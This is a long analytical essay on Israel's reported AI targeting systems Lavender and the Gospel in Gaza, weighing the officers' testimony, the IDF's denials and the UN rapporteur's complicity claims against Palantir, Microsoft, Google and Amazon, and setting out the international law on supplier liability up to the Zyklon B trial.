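# Lavender, the Gospel and the legal responsibility of those who supply Israel's military with AI

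## What Lavender and the Gospel are reported to do

Lavender and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) are software systems that Israel's military has used to help choose targets in the Gaza Strip. Lavender reportedly scores residents of Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures for attack. Both are decision-support systems, which advise a person who makes the decision, unlike weapons that select and attack targets themselves. Most other details are disputed, above all how much officers checked the output before acting on it.

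A UN expert has accused technology companies of sharing responsibility for the harm. That accusation combines three questions: whether a given strike was unlawful, whether a supplier's product contributed to it, and what the supplier knew. How the systems work is mostly relevant to the first question.

The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel, killed around 1,200 people and abducted about 240. Israel responded with a bombing campaign and then a ground invasion. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, according to the critical essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026). The essay adds that Israeli military officials, after routinely disputing the ministry's figures, reportedly accepted a toll of around 70,000 in January 2026. UN satellite analysis found damage to about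 78 percent of Gaza's structures by July 2025.

International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, sets three relevant rules. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives, and to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. Each attack is judged separately, on the information available to the commander beforehand, so a civilian death does not by itself prove a violation.

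### Lavender, from training data to bomb

Much of the public account comes from two investigations by one journalist, Yuval Abraham, for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, from November 2023, dealt with the Gospel and drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. For *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand involvement with AI targeting. The sources in both are anonymous. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, reproduces much of the text of *‘Lavender’*.

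The officers said that in earlier wars the military bombed people in their own homes only if they were senior commanders, and an officer first had to confirm each person's rank, find their address and establish when they were in. After 7 October, they said, the army decided it could bomb any operative of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever their rank. This increased the number of potential targets from a few dozen to tens of thousands. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. explained that nobody had a list of these people because Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war.

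To produce the list, the military fed Lavender data about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and the software identified features that those people shared. It then searched for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost every person a rating from 1 to 100. The actual features are secret, but a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, describes a very similar "target machine" and gives examples of features, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often.

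Officers set a threshold rating, and everyone above it became a potential target, so the length of the list depended on the threshold. The well-known figure of 37,000 people is the list at its longest. B. said that the number changed all the time, and that on days when targets ran short "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times officers also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the system then returned police officers and civil defence staff.

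About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right in about 90 percent of cases. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. For junior operatives, the only remaining check on identity was an officer's confirmation that the target was a man, often just by listening to a voice. The armed wings have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Each strike still had to pass a collateral damage review.

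The next step was to find the person. Surveillance systems could link nearly everyone in Gaza to a family house, which made the house the easiest place to strike. A tracking tool called Where's Daddy? followed thousands of people at once and alerted an officer when one of them came home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. One source told Abraham that they had added some 1,200 people to the tracking system on their own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped.

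Three officers said that the air force killed junior operatives only with unguided bombs, to save the expensive ones, which usually meant destroying the whole house. The military also set in advance how many civilians it would accept killing for each junior operative. One source put the limit at up to 15 and another at up to 20. For strikes on some senior commanders, it exceeded 100. Abraham compares these figures with those of a US general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State and needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. The American limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero.

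This allowance is the most legally damaging part of the account. Proportionality requires someone to weigh the harm of each strike against the value of its target, but the officers described a fixed number for everyone below a certain rank, with no weighing of individual cases.

The sources disagreed about how long the mass strikes on junior operatives lasted. An officer called E. said they lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. This is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. Approval to adopt Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war, and another source said that everyone on them went into the tracking systems only some weeks later, after Israeli brigades had entered Gaza. If E. is right, the automatic procedure barely had time to run. But A., who worked in a target operation room, recalled the high civilian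 allowance as the policy for most of A.'s service, while B. remembered an allowance of 15 in the first week, then five, then a higher number again. By April 2024, sources said, the army no longer generated junior targets in large numbers to bomb in their homes, partly because of American pressure and partly because most homes were already damaged or destroyed.

### What the error rate means

If Lavender was wrong about one person in ten, then at its peak it had wrongly marked 10 percent of 37,000, which is 3,700 people. A sample of several hundred cannot fix the rate that precisely, though. Suppose the staff checked 300 names and found 30 mistakes. The usual 95 percent range is then

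0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 300) = 0.10 ± 0.034

or 6.6 to 13.4 percent. Across 37,000 people that comes to roughly 2,400 to 5,000. A sample of 900 would narrow it to about 3,000 to 4,400.

Sampling error is the smallest problem with the range, which holds only if the sample resembled the people whom officers later marked. The threshold kept changing, and lowering it adds people who look less like known militants. The error rate at the peak was therefore probably higher than in the sample, but nobody outside the military can calculate by how much.

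The result of the check also depends on what counted as a correct answer. Abraham reports that it measured "affiliation with Hamas", but also treats the remaining 10 percent as people outside Hamas's military wing. A police officer on the Hamas government's payroll is affiliated with Hamas but may well not belong to its military wing. The law generally protects police and civil defence workers unless they belong to that wing or take a direct part in fighting. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry. If the reviewers used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

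A cruder check also casts doubt on the 10 percent error rate. +972 Magazine reported in November 2023 that Israel estimated Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Even if Lavender had found all of them, 7,000 of its 37,000 names, or about 19 percent, would have been wrong. Islamic Jihad's fighters could account for some of the 7,000, and the 30,000 was a rough estimate, so the 19 percent is not a reliable replacement for the 10 percent.

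B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a target had given a phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the military then bombed at home. A check on names might not catch these errors, because the name could be right even when the wrong person was in the house.

However, a person marked by Lavender was not necessarily killed. Fifteen civilian deaths for each of the 37,000 people marked would come to 555,000, and the Health Ministry counted about 15,000 dead in the first six weeks. Either the military struck only a fraction of the people on the list or most strikes killed far fewer civilians than allowed, and probably both. So 3,700 is an estimate of wrong entries on the list at one moment. It leaves out everyone who died beside a correctly identified operative, deaths that a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have prevented. By the officers' account, those people were the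 larger group. A. described a typical house as containing one operative and ten civilians, most of them women and children.

### The Gospel and the supply of targets

The public knows less about how the Gospel works, although the military has been more willing to discuss it. According to Abraham's sources, it works through more data than even tens of thousands of analysts could handle and suggests sites to bomb, including the homes of suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. An officer reviews each target before an attack but, according to one former officer, "need not spend a lot of time on them".

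The same sources sorted the targets of Israeli air strikes into four kinds: ordinary military targets, such as rocket launchers and armed cells; tunnels, often underneath homes; the family homes of suspected operatives; and "power targets", meaning high-rises, universities, banks and government offices. Three sources who had worked on power targets said the aim was to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. By the military's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days of the war were power targets. Abraham's sources were describing air strikes in general and tied the Gospel specifically only to private homes, though later writers often present all four kinds as its output.

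Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, supplied the best-known number. In an interview with the Israeli news site Ynet, Kochavi said that during the May 2021 operation the machine generated 100 new targets a day, where the military had once produced 50 a year. The figures that +972 Magazine gathered for successive campaigns, with the daily rate worked out, show the change of scale:

| Campaign | Targets struck | Days | Per day |
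|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Sources said the air force ran out of targets of military value within ten days to three weeks in 2014 and 2021. The Gospel is a plausible reason this did not happen in 2023, but the 15,000 covers targets of every kind and from every source. At 100 a day the system would have needed 150 days to produce that many, so either it had become much faster or the military was drawing on a stockpile. Any stockpile was limited. Ben Daniel relays an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth that, about 48 hours into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved ones. This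 fits B.'s description of officers shouting for more targets, a demand that software made it possible to meet.

### What Human Rights Watch could confirm

In September 2024 Human Rights Watch published a question-and-answer document on four of the Israeli military's digital tools: Lavender, the Gospel, Where's Daddy? and a system for monitoring evacuations by mobile phone location. It drew on Israeli officials' public statements, media reports, interviews with experts and journalists, and apparently operational data that its researchers had found in May 2024 in the source code of the military's evacuation website. The data included population figures and a running count of attacks for each of 620 blocks of Gaza.

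In a February 2023 presentation, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that uses positive-unlabeled learning. Developers ordinarily train a classifier on examples of both kinds, here militants and civilians. In positive-unlabeled learning, they have confirmed examples of only one kind, here militants. Everyone else is unlabelled and could be either, and the algorithm ranks them by how closely they resemble the confirmed cases. Human Rights Watch calls the result largely "unsubstantiated guesswork". That slightly overstates the problem, because a manual check of a random sample can measure how often the guesses are right, and the officers say the military made one. But the system still has no confirmed civilians to learn from, and if the confirmed militants are chosen too loosely, people who resemble those wrongly included will also rank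 higher.

The organisation confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but it confirmed no other technical details. It believes the tool in the presentation is either Lavender or something built on the same technology, and thinks the Gospel probably uses the same kind of learning. It could not document when or where the military used any of these tools, or what other intelligence it combined with them. It relied on press reports for its account of the thin human checks, so its document does not independently confirm Abraham's central claim.

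Human Rights Watch also rejected the common description of these systems as autonomous weapons, because a human separately decides on each attack and carries it out. It worried about the quality of that decision, and in particular about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much, even against contrary evidence. The term fits only part of what Abraham's officers described, because automation bias is a habit people fall into without noticing when they are supposed to be checking, and these officers said the army had told them they need not check. Human Rights Watch argued that if Israeli forces acted on Lavender's output without sufficient scrutiny and civilians came to harm, they violated the laws of war and may have committed war crimes.

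### The military's answer

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies nearly all of this, most fully in an article last updated on 19 October 2026 (IDF, 2024). It says that neither tool selects targets. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about operatives in Gaza, and says a person's presence in it cannot be the sole basis for treating them as a target. It says Habsora (the Gospel) draws together separate datasets and suggests physical objects that an analyst might look at more closely.

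An analyst must independently examine the basis for any suggestion and decide whether the person or object meets the legal definition of a target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve the finding. An operational commander, not the analyst, then decides whether to strike, after hearing operational, legal and humanitarian advice. The rules require a separate assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm for every strike and do not permit approval by category, which contradicts the reported allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths. In its reply to the Guardian, which published Abraham's findings alongside +972, the IDF added that most of its munitions were precision-guided and that it "outright rejects" any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

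Such tools can be legally defended even if they make mistakes. A member of an organised armed group is a lawful target whatever their rank, and Human Rights Watch accepts that the law allows attacks on valid targets in their homes if the other rules are met. Whether commanders acted lawfully depends on what they knew before the strike, and a tool that assembles more of the available intelligence ought to help them take precautions. In a statement to the Washington Post, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the military said the tools had if anything "minimized collateral damage". Some of Abraham's own sources also defended the tools. One of them, B., said that the machine "did it coldly" and that this "made it easier", and trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

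This defence depends on the analyst's independent check, and the military's account has two weaknesses. First, its denials fit poorly with what its officers have said in public. The military told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But in the Unit 8200 presentation of 2023, the speaker described software that ranks people by their similarity to known militants, with a threshold that officers set, and said it was first used in May 2021. The speaker also stressed that people "of flesh and blood" take the decisions. That tool may not be Lavender, in which case the denial is narrower than it sounds. On the Gospel, the military praised automatic tools that "produce targets at a fast pace" in a statement of 2 November 2023, while the current article says that the tools do not generate targets on their own. *Expedient or Reckless?*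 (2024), a comparison of the two accounts on the legal blog Opinio Juris, noted that the military did not appear to deny using digital technology to increase the production of targets.

The article's other weakness is that it mostly describes what the rules require, while the officers described what people did. Both accounts could be accurate if units ignored the rules, or if somebody relaxed them in October 2023. The article gives no figures for how long analysts spent on a target or how often they rejected a suggestion, which would do much to settle the question.

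### What has come out since

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a mid-2024 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the evidence suggested that the military put speed before accuracy, but that nobody could fully test the claims without access to its systems. Later publications have added testimony, but still without that access.

The largest addition is the documentary *NAZA*, named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, which premiered at the Venice film festival in September 2026. In *‘NAZA’*, its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), describe interviewing 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. One recounted hundreds of cases of approving a strike while knowing that a family was at home, going about its evening. There are many more witnesses than before, but the same journalist found them, they are again anonymous,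 and some of their testimony appeared in the earlier articles, so the film is only partly new evidence.

In a June 2026 legal study, Woodcock and Rehak, an international lawyer and a computer scientist, argue that Lavender's use leads to systematic violations of the laws of war. In an interview about the study, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), they credit journalistic investigations for what they know about the data that feeds the system, so their legal conclusion, too, is only as strong as the testimony of Abraham's officers. In its October 2026 update, the military still calls the central allegations "completely false".

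## The accusation against technology suppliers and their answers

The fullest accusation against the companies that supply Israel's military came in July 2025 from Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on human rights in the occupied Palestinian territory. A special rapporteur is an unpaid, independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to investigate and report on a subject. Albanese cannot compel anyone to give evidence, and her conclusions are not legally binding. Her statement that a company is complicit is an allegation that a court might or might not uphold.

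*From economy of occupation to economy of genocide* (Albanese, 2025) covers arms makers, builders, banks and universities as well as technology firms. Albanese drew on more than 200 submissions, some confidential, and built a database of about 1,000 companies and other bodies. She put her allegations to more than 45 of those she names, and 18 replied. Eight of the report's 99 paragraphs deal with surveillance technology, and one sentence in those eight mentions Lavender and the Gospel.

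### The argument for withdrawal

Albanese starts from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They describe what states and companies should do to prevent and remedy abuses, but they are not a treaty. Under the principles, companies should carry out human rights due diligence, meaning checks to find and deal with harm connected to their business, and these checks should be more demanding in a war. On Albanese's reading, companies have this responsibility whatever governments do, and obeying local law is no defence.

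She argues that companies have been "on notice for decades", because human rights groups and UN bodies have documented violations in the territory since 1967. Proper checks would have revealed the danger well before October 2023. A company that makes careful checks and then carries on as before is still responsible, because its responsibility depends on how its conduct affects people and what it did to avert the harm.

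The last part of Albanese's argument relies on recent court proceedings, above all the International Court of Justice's 2024 opinion that Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory is unlawful. She concludes that companies have a prima facie responsibility to withdraw "totally and unconditionally" from anything associated with the occupation, meaning that the responsibility holds unless it is rebutted. She writes that those that stay "may be found to have knowingly contributed" to crimes that include apartheid and genocide.

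Albanese argues that the occupation as a whole is the wrong, so she does not need to show that a company's product played a part in any particular air strike. That makes the case against a cloud provider much easier to build, but it also means the case reveals little about Lavender. She also writes of genocide as an established fact, although the question is still undecided in the proceedings she cites.

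### Cause, contribute or directly linked

How much a company must do depends on how closely it is involved. Albanese's legal annex borrows a test from UN guidance on business in conflict zones, in which a company asks itself three questions:

1. Is there actual or potential harm to human rights, or a conflict, connected to its activities, products or services?
2. Do its activities increase the risk of that harm?
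3. Would its activities be enough on their own to produce the harm?

| Answers | The company's position | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to all three | It causes the harm | Stop, and provide remedies and reparations |
| Yes to 1 and 2 only | It contributes to the harm | End its own part, use its influence to reduce the rest, and help with remedies |
| Yes to 1 only | It is directly linked to the harm | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm, and consider leaving if that fails |

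For a software supplier, the outcome depends almost entirely on question 2, whether its product raised the risk of harm. Question 1 excludes almost no companies, because the annex states that any company operating in a conflict will always be involved in harm in one of the three ways. Question 3 excludes nearly every software company, because the harm also requires someone else to drop the bomb. Question 2 is a factual matter, and answering it takes evidence about what the military did with the product.

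The annex is not quite consistent, because elsewhere it defines causing harm as activity "essential" to the abuse, rather than activity that is enough to produce it. Cloud storage might be essential to a mass surveillance system without being enough to create one, so its supplier would cause the harm under the definition but only contribute to it under the test. Albanese also argues that a company directly linked to an abuse becomes a contributor if it fails to end the relationship.

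### American sanctions on Albanese

The United States imposed sanctions on Albanese in the month the report appeared. According to Particle.news' *U.S. Removes Sanctions on UN Rapporteur Francesca Albanese*, the Trump administration sanctioned her for publicly urging prosecutions by the International Criminal Court and national authorities, and for sending letters naming more than 60 companies. Other UN experts condemned the sanctions as an attack on the independence of the UN's human rights investigators, and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for their reversal.

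Albanese's husband and daughter challenged the sanctions in court. On 13 May 2026 a federal judge in Washington issued a preliminary injunction on the ground that the sanctions punished her for her speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *UN Rapporteur’s Family Gets Early Relief From Trump Sanctions* (2026). The Treasury took her off its list a week later, according to Reuters (2026), but put her back before the end of the month. In June an appeals court allowed the government to reinstate the sanctions while the family's case continues, according to Israel National News' *US appeals court reinstates sanctions on anti-Israel UN envoy Francesca Albanese* (2026).

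That is the latest reported decision on Albanese's listing. *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* (Hurowitz, 2026) describes a November ruling that extended free-speech protection against the Criminal Court sanctions to all Americans, but Albanese is Italian. The litigation is about free speech, not the accuracy of her report.

### Palantir

Palantir, an American company that sells software for combining and analysing data, received one of Albanese's letters in April 2025. It is also the company people most often connect with Lavender.

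Albanese writes that Israel's military developed Lavender, the Gospel and the tracking tool Where's Daddy? She finds "reasonable grounds to believe" that Palantir has provided predictive policing technology, infrastructure for building and deploying military software quickly, and its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which combines battlefield data in real time for automated decision-making. She does not write that Palantir supplied Lavender or the Gospel, or that any of its products runs them.

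Later accounts blurred the distinction. Willberg and Collins-Widders wrote in *Summary of the UN Special Rapporteur’s Report on Corporate Complicity* that the military's AI systems had reshaped warfare "with the help of companies like Palantir". The Nation had already claimed, in an April 2024 article that Albanese cites and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpts, that software "such as that from Palantir" helps the military select targets, though it conceded that the company does not disclose operational details.

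Palantir denies the connection. In an April 2025 letter to the Resource Centre, Palantir (2025) said that Lavender and the Gospel predated and were independent of its partnership with Israel's defence ministry, announced in January 2024. Palantir's *Response to the UN SRHRP Letter* (2025), sent to Albanese that May, added that the company had not provided the technology for either system and was not involved with them. Novara Media's *Palantir’s ‘Progressive’ Manifesto* reports that the head of Palantir's British business repeated the denial on the BBC in 2026.

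The dates support Palantir's claim that it did not build the systems. Israel's former chief of staff described a machine that was producing targets in May 2021, and the officers Abraham interviewed said that the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Palantir says it began working with the defence ministry only after 7 October. Only Palantir's word supports its claim that it had no later involvement, but nobody has published evidence against that claim.

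Albanese's wording also became more cautious. In the April letter, as Palantir quotes it, she saw reasonable grounds to believe that AIP "is being used in Gaza". In the final report she claims only that Palantir has provided AIP. She cites Palantir's reply as evidence that the company expanded its work for the military, but the passage omits the denial in the same reply.

Of her three allegations, the one about AIP is well supported. *Palantir Technologies Inc*, a profile by the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation that campaigns against Palantir's military work, reports that the company's chief technology officer listed AIP in February 2024 among the products that Israel's military and intelligence agencies use. The profile also cites a biography of Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, according to which the military used Palantir's software in several raids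 in Gaza that freed hostages.

The predictive policing claim is weaker. AFSC cites a source linking Palantir to tools that Israel used between 2014 and 2017 to find and arrest hundreds of Palestinians it thought might turn violent. Palantir replies that it has never supported predictive policing anywhere, and that before the war it sold only to civilian agencies in Israel. According to another source in the profile, Israeli military intelligence tried a Palantir product in 2014 but chose an internal system instead. If so, Palantir's account is incomplete, but the military also preferred to build its own tools.

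AFSC also notes that Palantir's denials do not mention Where's Daddy?, which leaves open the possibility that Palantir powers that system. Nobody has ruled this out, but the omission is not evidence for it.

Albanese cites two signs that Palantir had "executive-level knowledge and purpose" regarding Israel's unlawful use of force. The company held a board meeting in Tel Aviv in January 2024 "in solidarity", and in April 2025 Karp replied "mostly terrorists, that's true" to an accusation that it had killed Palestinians. This evidence is thin, because supporting a country at war is not the same as knowing that its attacks are unlawful, and members of an armed group are lawful targets. By saying "mostly", Karp conceded that other people died, but not that he knew of any unlawful strike.

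### Microsoft

Far more is known about Microsoft, because it commissioned two reviews and published their main findings. Albanese accuses it of integrating its technology across Israel's military since 2003 and of providing Azure, its cloud platform, when the military's internal cloud became overloaded in October 2023. According to SC Media's summary of Associated Press reporting, the defence ministry used Azure to store intelligence, translate communications and "fuel AI systems tied to airstrikes".

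Microsoft (2025) announced in May that an internal review and an outside firm had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents. But Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defense ministry did on government cloud services from other providers. The finding therefore covered only part of the ministry's computing and relied on what Microsoft's staff knew and had written down.

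On 6 August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the unit had a "customised and segregated area" of the platform, and the system took in millions of calls a day for officers to replay and analyse. According to leaked documents, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were stored in the Netherlands and a smaller amount in Ireland. At standard telephone quality (64 kilobits a second), 11,500 terabytes could hold about 400 million hours of speech, though it is unclear whether all of the data belonged to Unit 8200.

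Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) wrote that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The investigators searched Microsoft's financial records, emails and internal documents but never opened the customer's files, so they could not check for themselves what the ministry was storing.

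Like the first review, the second covered only Microsoft's side of the relationship, yet it found what the first had missed. This time journalists had told the company where to look, and Smith thanked the Guardian for information from outside Microsoft. In a shareholder proposal, the faith-based group IPJC (2026) complains that the newspaper, not Microsoft's own due diligence, identified the misuse. The complaint is fair because, although customer privacy explains why Microsoft did not listen to the recordings, it does not explain why the first review overlooked records the company already held.

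Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and others wanted Microsoft to go further. In a letter published in Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025), they urged the company to suspend all business that was contributing to grave abuses by Israeli government bodies.

The inquiry ended in June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reported that Covington's findings had not changed and promised five improvements:

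- stronger human rights checks before it signs national security contracts;
- closer oversight of employees who hold security clearances in certain foreign countries;
- periodic reviews of how its policies apply when a project or the political situation changes;
- more guidance for staff on acceptable use;
- new ways to raise concerns, including anonymously.

The defence ministry remains a Microsoft customer for software, cloud services and AI, including translation. Microsoft also noted press reports that the ministry planned to move the disputed data to a competitor's cloud. If it did, the suspension may have changed little except where the recordings are kept.

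The summary does not mention that the inquiry examined whether some employees in Tel Aviv had felt torn between the company and the military, as Davies and Abraham (2026) report in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel’s use*. Several of those who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were reservists. Senior people at headquarters worried that Israeli staff had not been fully open about what they knew. Microsoft has said that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was unaware that the unit was storing intercepted calls. If that is right, some employees may have known far more than the company's leaders.

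The evidence about surveillance is therefore strong. It includes detailed reporting, leaked documents, and Microsoft's decision to act against an important customer after checking its own records. The link to Lavender is an inference. Lavender reportedly relies on surveillance data, so a huge store of phone calls could feed it, but Microsoft's findings do not mention Lavender, the Gospel or any air strike. Proving the link would require showing that data or services on Azure went into one of those systems and that the system's output led to a particular attack.

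### Google, Amazon and Project Nimbus

In 2021 Israel awarded Google and Amazon a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, for cloud services across its government. According to Albanese, the defence ministry largely funds it, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft provided critical cloud and AI infrastructure when the military's own cloud overloaded. She also cites an Israeli colonel who in July 2024 called cloud technology a weapon in every sense of the word and named the three companies. His remark shows how much the military valued the cloud, but not which programs it ran there.

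Google has said that Nimbus provides its ordinary commercial cloud to government ministries, which must follow Google's terms of use, and that the work is not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence. That description is hard to reconcile with the defence ministry paying for most of the contract, although "not directed at" military tasks does not mean that the contract excludes them. Amazon has said less. Microsoft said in May 2025 that the defence ministry's government cloud runs on other companies' services. It did not name them, but Nimbus is the obvious candidate.

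When the contract was signed, Israeli officials told the press that it barred Google and Amazon from shutting down services under boycott pressure or refusing them to particular government bodies. The full contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether either company could cut off one military unit for misuse, as Microsoft did. If they could not, they signed away the influence that the Guiding Principles expect a company to use.

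### The suppliers' general case

The suppliers' best argument, which Albanese's report supports, is that Israel's military developed its own targeting systems. Microsoft made the same point in May 2025, when it said that militaries typically use their own software or defence contractors' software for such operations, and that it had supplied no such software. On this view, a cloud company sells storage, computing power and translation to thousands of customers, and one customer's decision to bomb a house is too remote from that sale for the seller to be responsible.

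Privacy strengthens the argument, because a company cannot easily be blamed for not reading its customers' files when it has good reason not to. A provider that read them to check on customers' behaviour would be dangerous to hospitals, newspapers and human rights groups, and Smith presented the refusal to read them as a matter of principle.

But this defence fits an ordinary sale better than a close working relationship. In the weeks after 7 October, Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages, beyond its normal commercial terms. It says it approved some requests and refused others. That may well have been responsible, but to judge each request Microsoft had to learn something about its purpose. Microsoft employees were also managing Unit 8200's projects.

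The companies also say that Israel has legitimate needs. It had just suffered a massacre, Hamas was holding hostages, and its computer networks needed protection from attack. Palantir argues that helping the US military to fight and win wars is "itself, a moral good", and describes its work in Israel as part of its support for American allies. It adds that its software leaves the most consequential decisions to human experts, and it objects to press articles about its work that treat genocide as established when no court has ruled on it. The total withdrawal that Albanese demands would end lawful and even life-saving uses of the technology along with the abuses.

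That is a serious objection to total withdrawal, but not to selective limits. Microsoft disabled the services it was worried about and kept protecting Israel's networks.

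## When a company or its executives can be held liable

The UN Guiding Principles describe what a company ought to do, while a criminal court decides the narrower question of whether a particular defendant helped somebody commit a particular crime. To convict a supplier of aiding and abetting, a prosecutor must prove that somebody committed the crime, that the supplier's help contributed to it sufficiently, and that the supplier gave that help with a guilty state of mind. People who sue a supplier for damages on the same basis must prove much the same things to a lower standard, and they also need a law that allows them to sue.

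A crime is harder to prove than a violation of the laws of war. A state can break the rule on precaution through carelessness, but an individual commits a war crime only by acting intentionally or, in some courts, recklessly. An officer who bombs a family after an honest mistake about who lives there has probably committed no crime, in which case a supplier can't have aided one.

### Knowledge or purpose

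Courts disagree about how guilty the supplier's state of mind has to be.

| Test | Contribution | State of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Customary international law | Help with a substantial effect on the crime | Knowledge that the help assists the crime |
| Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(c) | Assistance, including providing the means | The purpose of facilitating the crime |
| Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(d) | Any other contribution to a crime by a group with a common purpose | Intent to contribute, plus either the aim of furthering the group's criminal purpose or knowledge that it intends the crime |

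Customary international law consists of rules that bind all states because states follow them in practice and accept them as law. Under its test for aiding and abetting, which the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Sierra Leone applied, a supplier who knows that the goods will help a customer commit a crime is guilty even if the supplier's only motive is payment.

In 2013 appeals judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted Momčilo Perišić, a former chief of the Yugoslav army's general staff, because the prosecution had not shown that he directed his aid to the Bosnian Serb army specifically at its crimes, rather than at its war effort in general. This added requirement would have been very useful to technology companies, but the tribunal rejected it in another case less than a year later.

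The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, sets a stricter test for liability. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who assists "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and in a 2016 judgment on witness tampering the court held that knowledge alone does not meet this test. A dealer who sells to a customer he knows will commit murder can therefore argue that his only purpose was profit. A prosecutor could reply that a dealer who is certain the customer will use the goods to commit a crime does intend to help.

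Article 25(3)(d) may avoid the problem, because knowledge of a group's criminal intention can be enough. In 2014 the court convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, under it, partly for helping to supply weapons to fighters who then massacred villagers at Bogoro. But the judges required a significant contribution to the crime itself, and an army at war does not become a criminal group just because some of its members commit crimes. A prosecutor would have to identify people inside the Israeli military who shared a plan to carry out unlawful attacks.

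The court could try Microsoft's chief executive but not Microsoft, because Article 25(1) limits its jurisdiction to "natural persons", meaning human beings. Negotiators in Rome considered a French proposal to include companies but dropped it, mainly because many countries' criminal law then had no way to convict a company. The court's judges have held that they have jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because Palestine is a member, which Israel disputes. If they are right, an American executive could in principle face charges at the court, although the United States has never joined.

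Some national courts can go further. France and the Netherlands prosecute companies. In 2021, in a case about the cement maker Lafarge's payments to armed groups in Syria, France's highest court held that an accomplice to crimes against humanity must know of the crimes but need not share the perpetrators' aim. The same year, French judges charged Amesys, which had sold an internet surveillance system to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, with complicity in torture.

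### Zyklon B

The classic conviction of a supplier came from a British military court in Hamburg in March 1946. *The Zyklon B Case*, the UN War Crimes Commission's account of the trial, describes how Bruno Tesch's firm sold a poison gas for killing lice and other vermin. One customer, the SS, used the gas to murder prisoners at Auschwitz and other camps. The firm did not handle the gas, which went straight from the manufacturer to the customer. Tesch stood trial with his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and the firm's senior gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn.

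The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told it that it had to be sure of three facts: that the gas had killed Allied nationals, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it was to be used to kill people. Tesch's lawyer argued that supplying a material with "quite legitimate purposes" was no war crime. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, and both were hanged.

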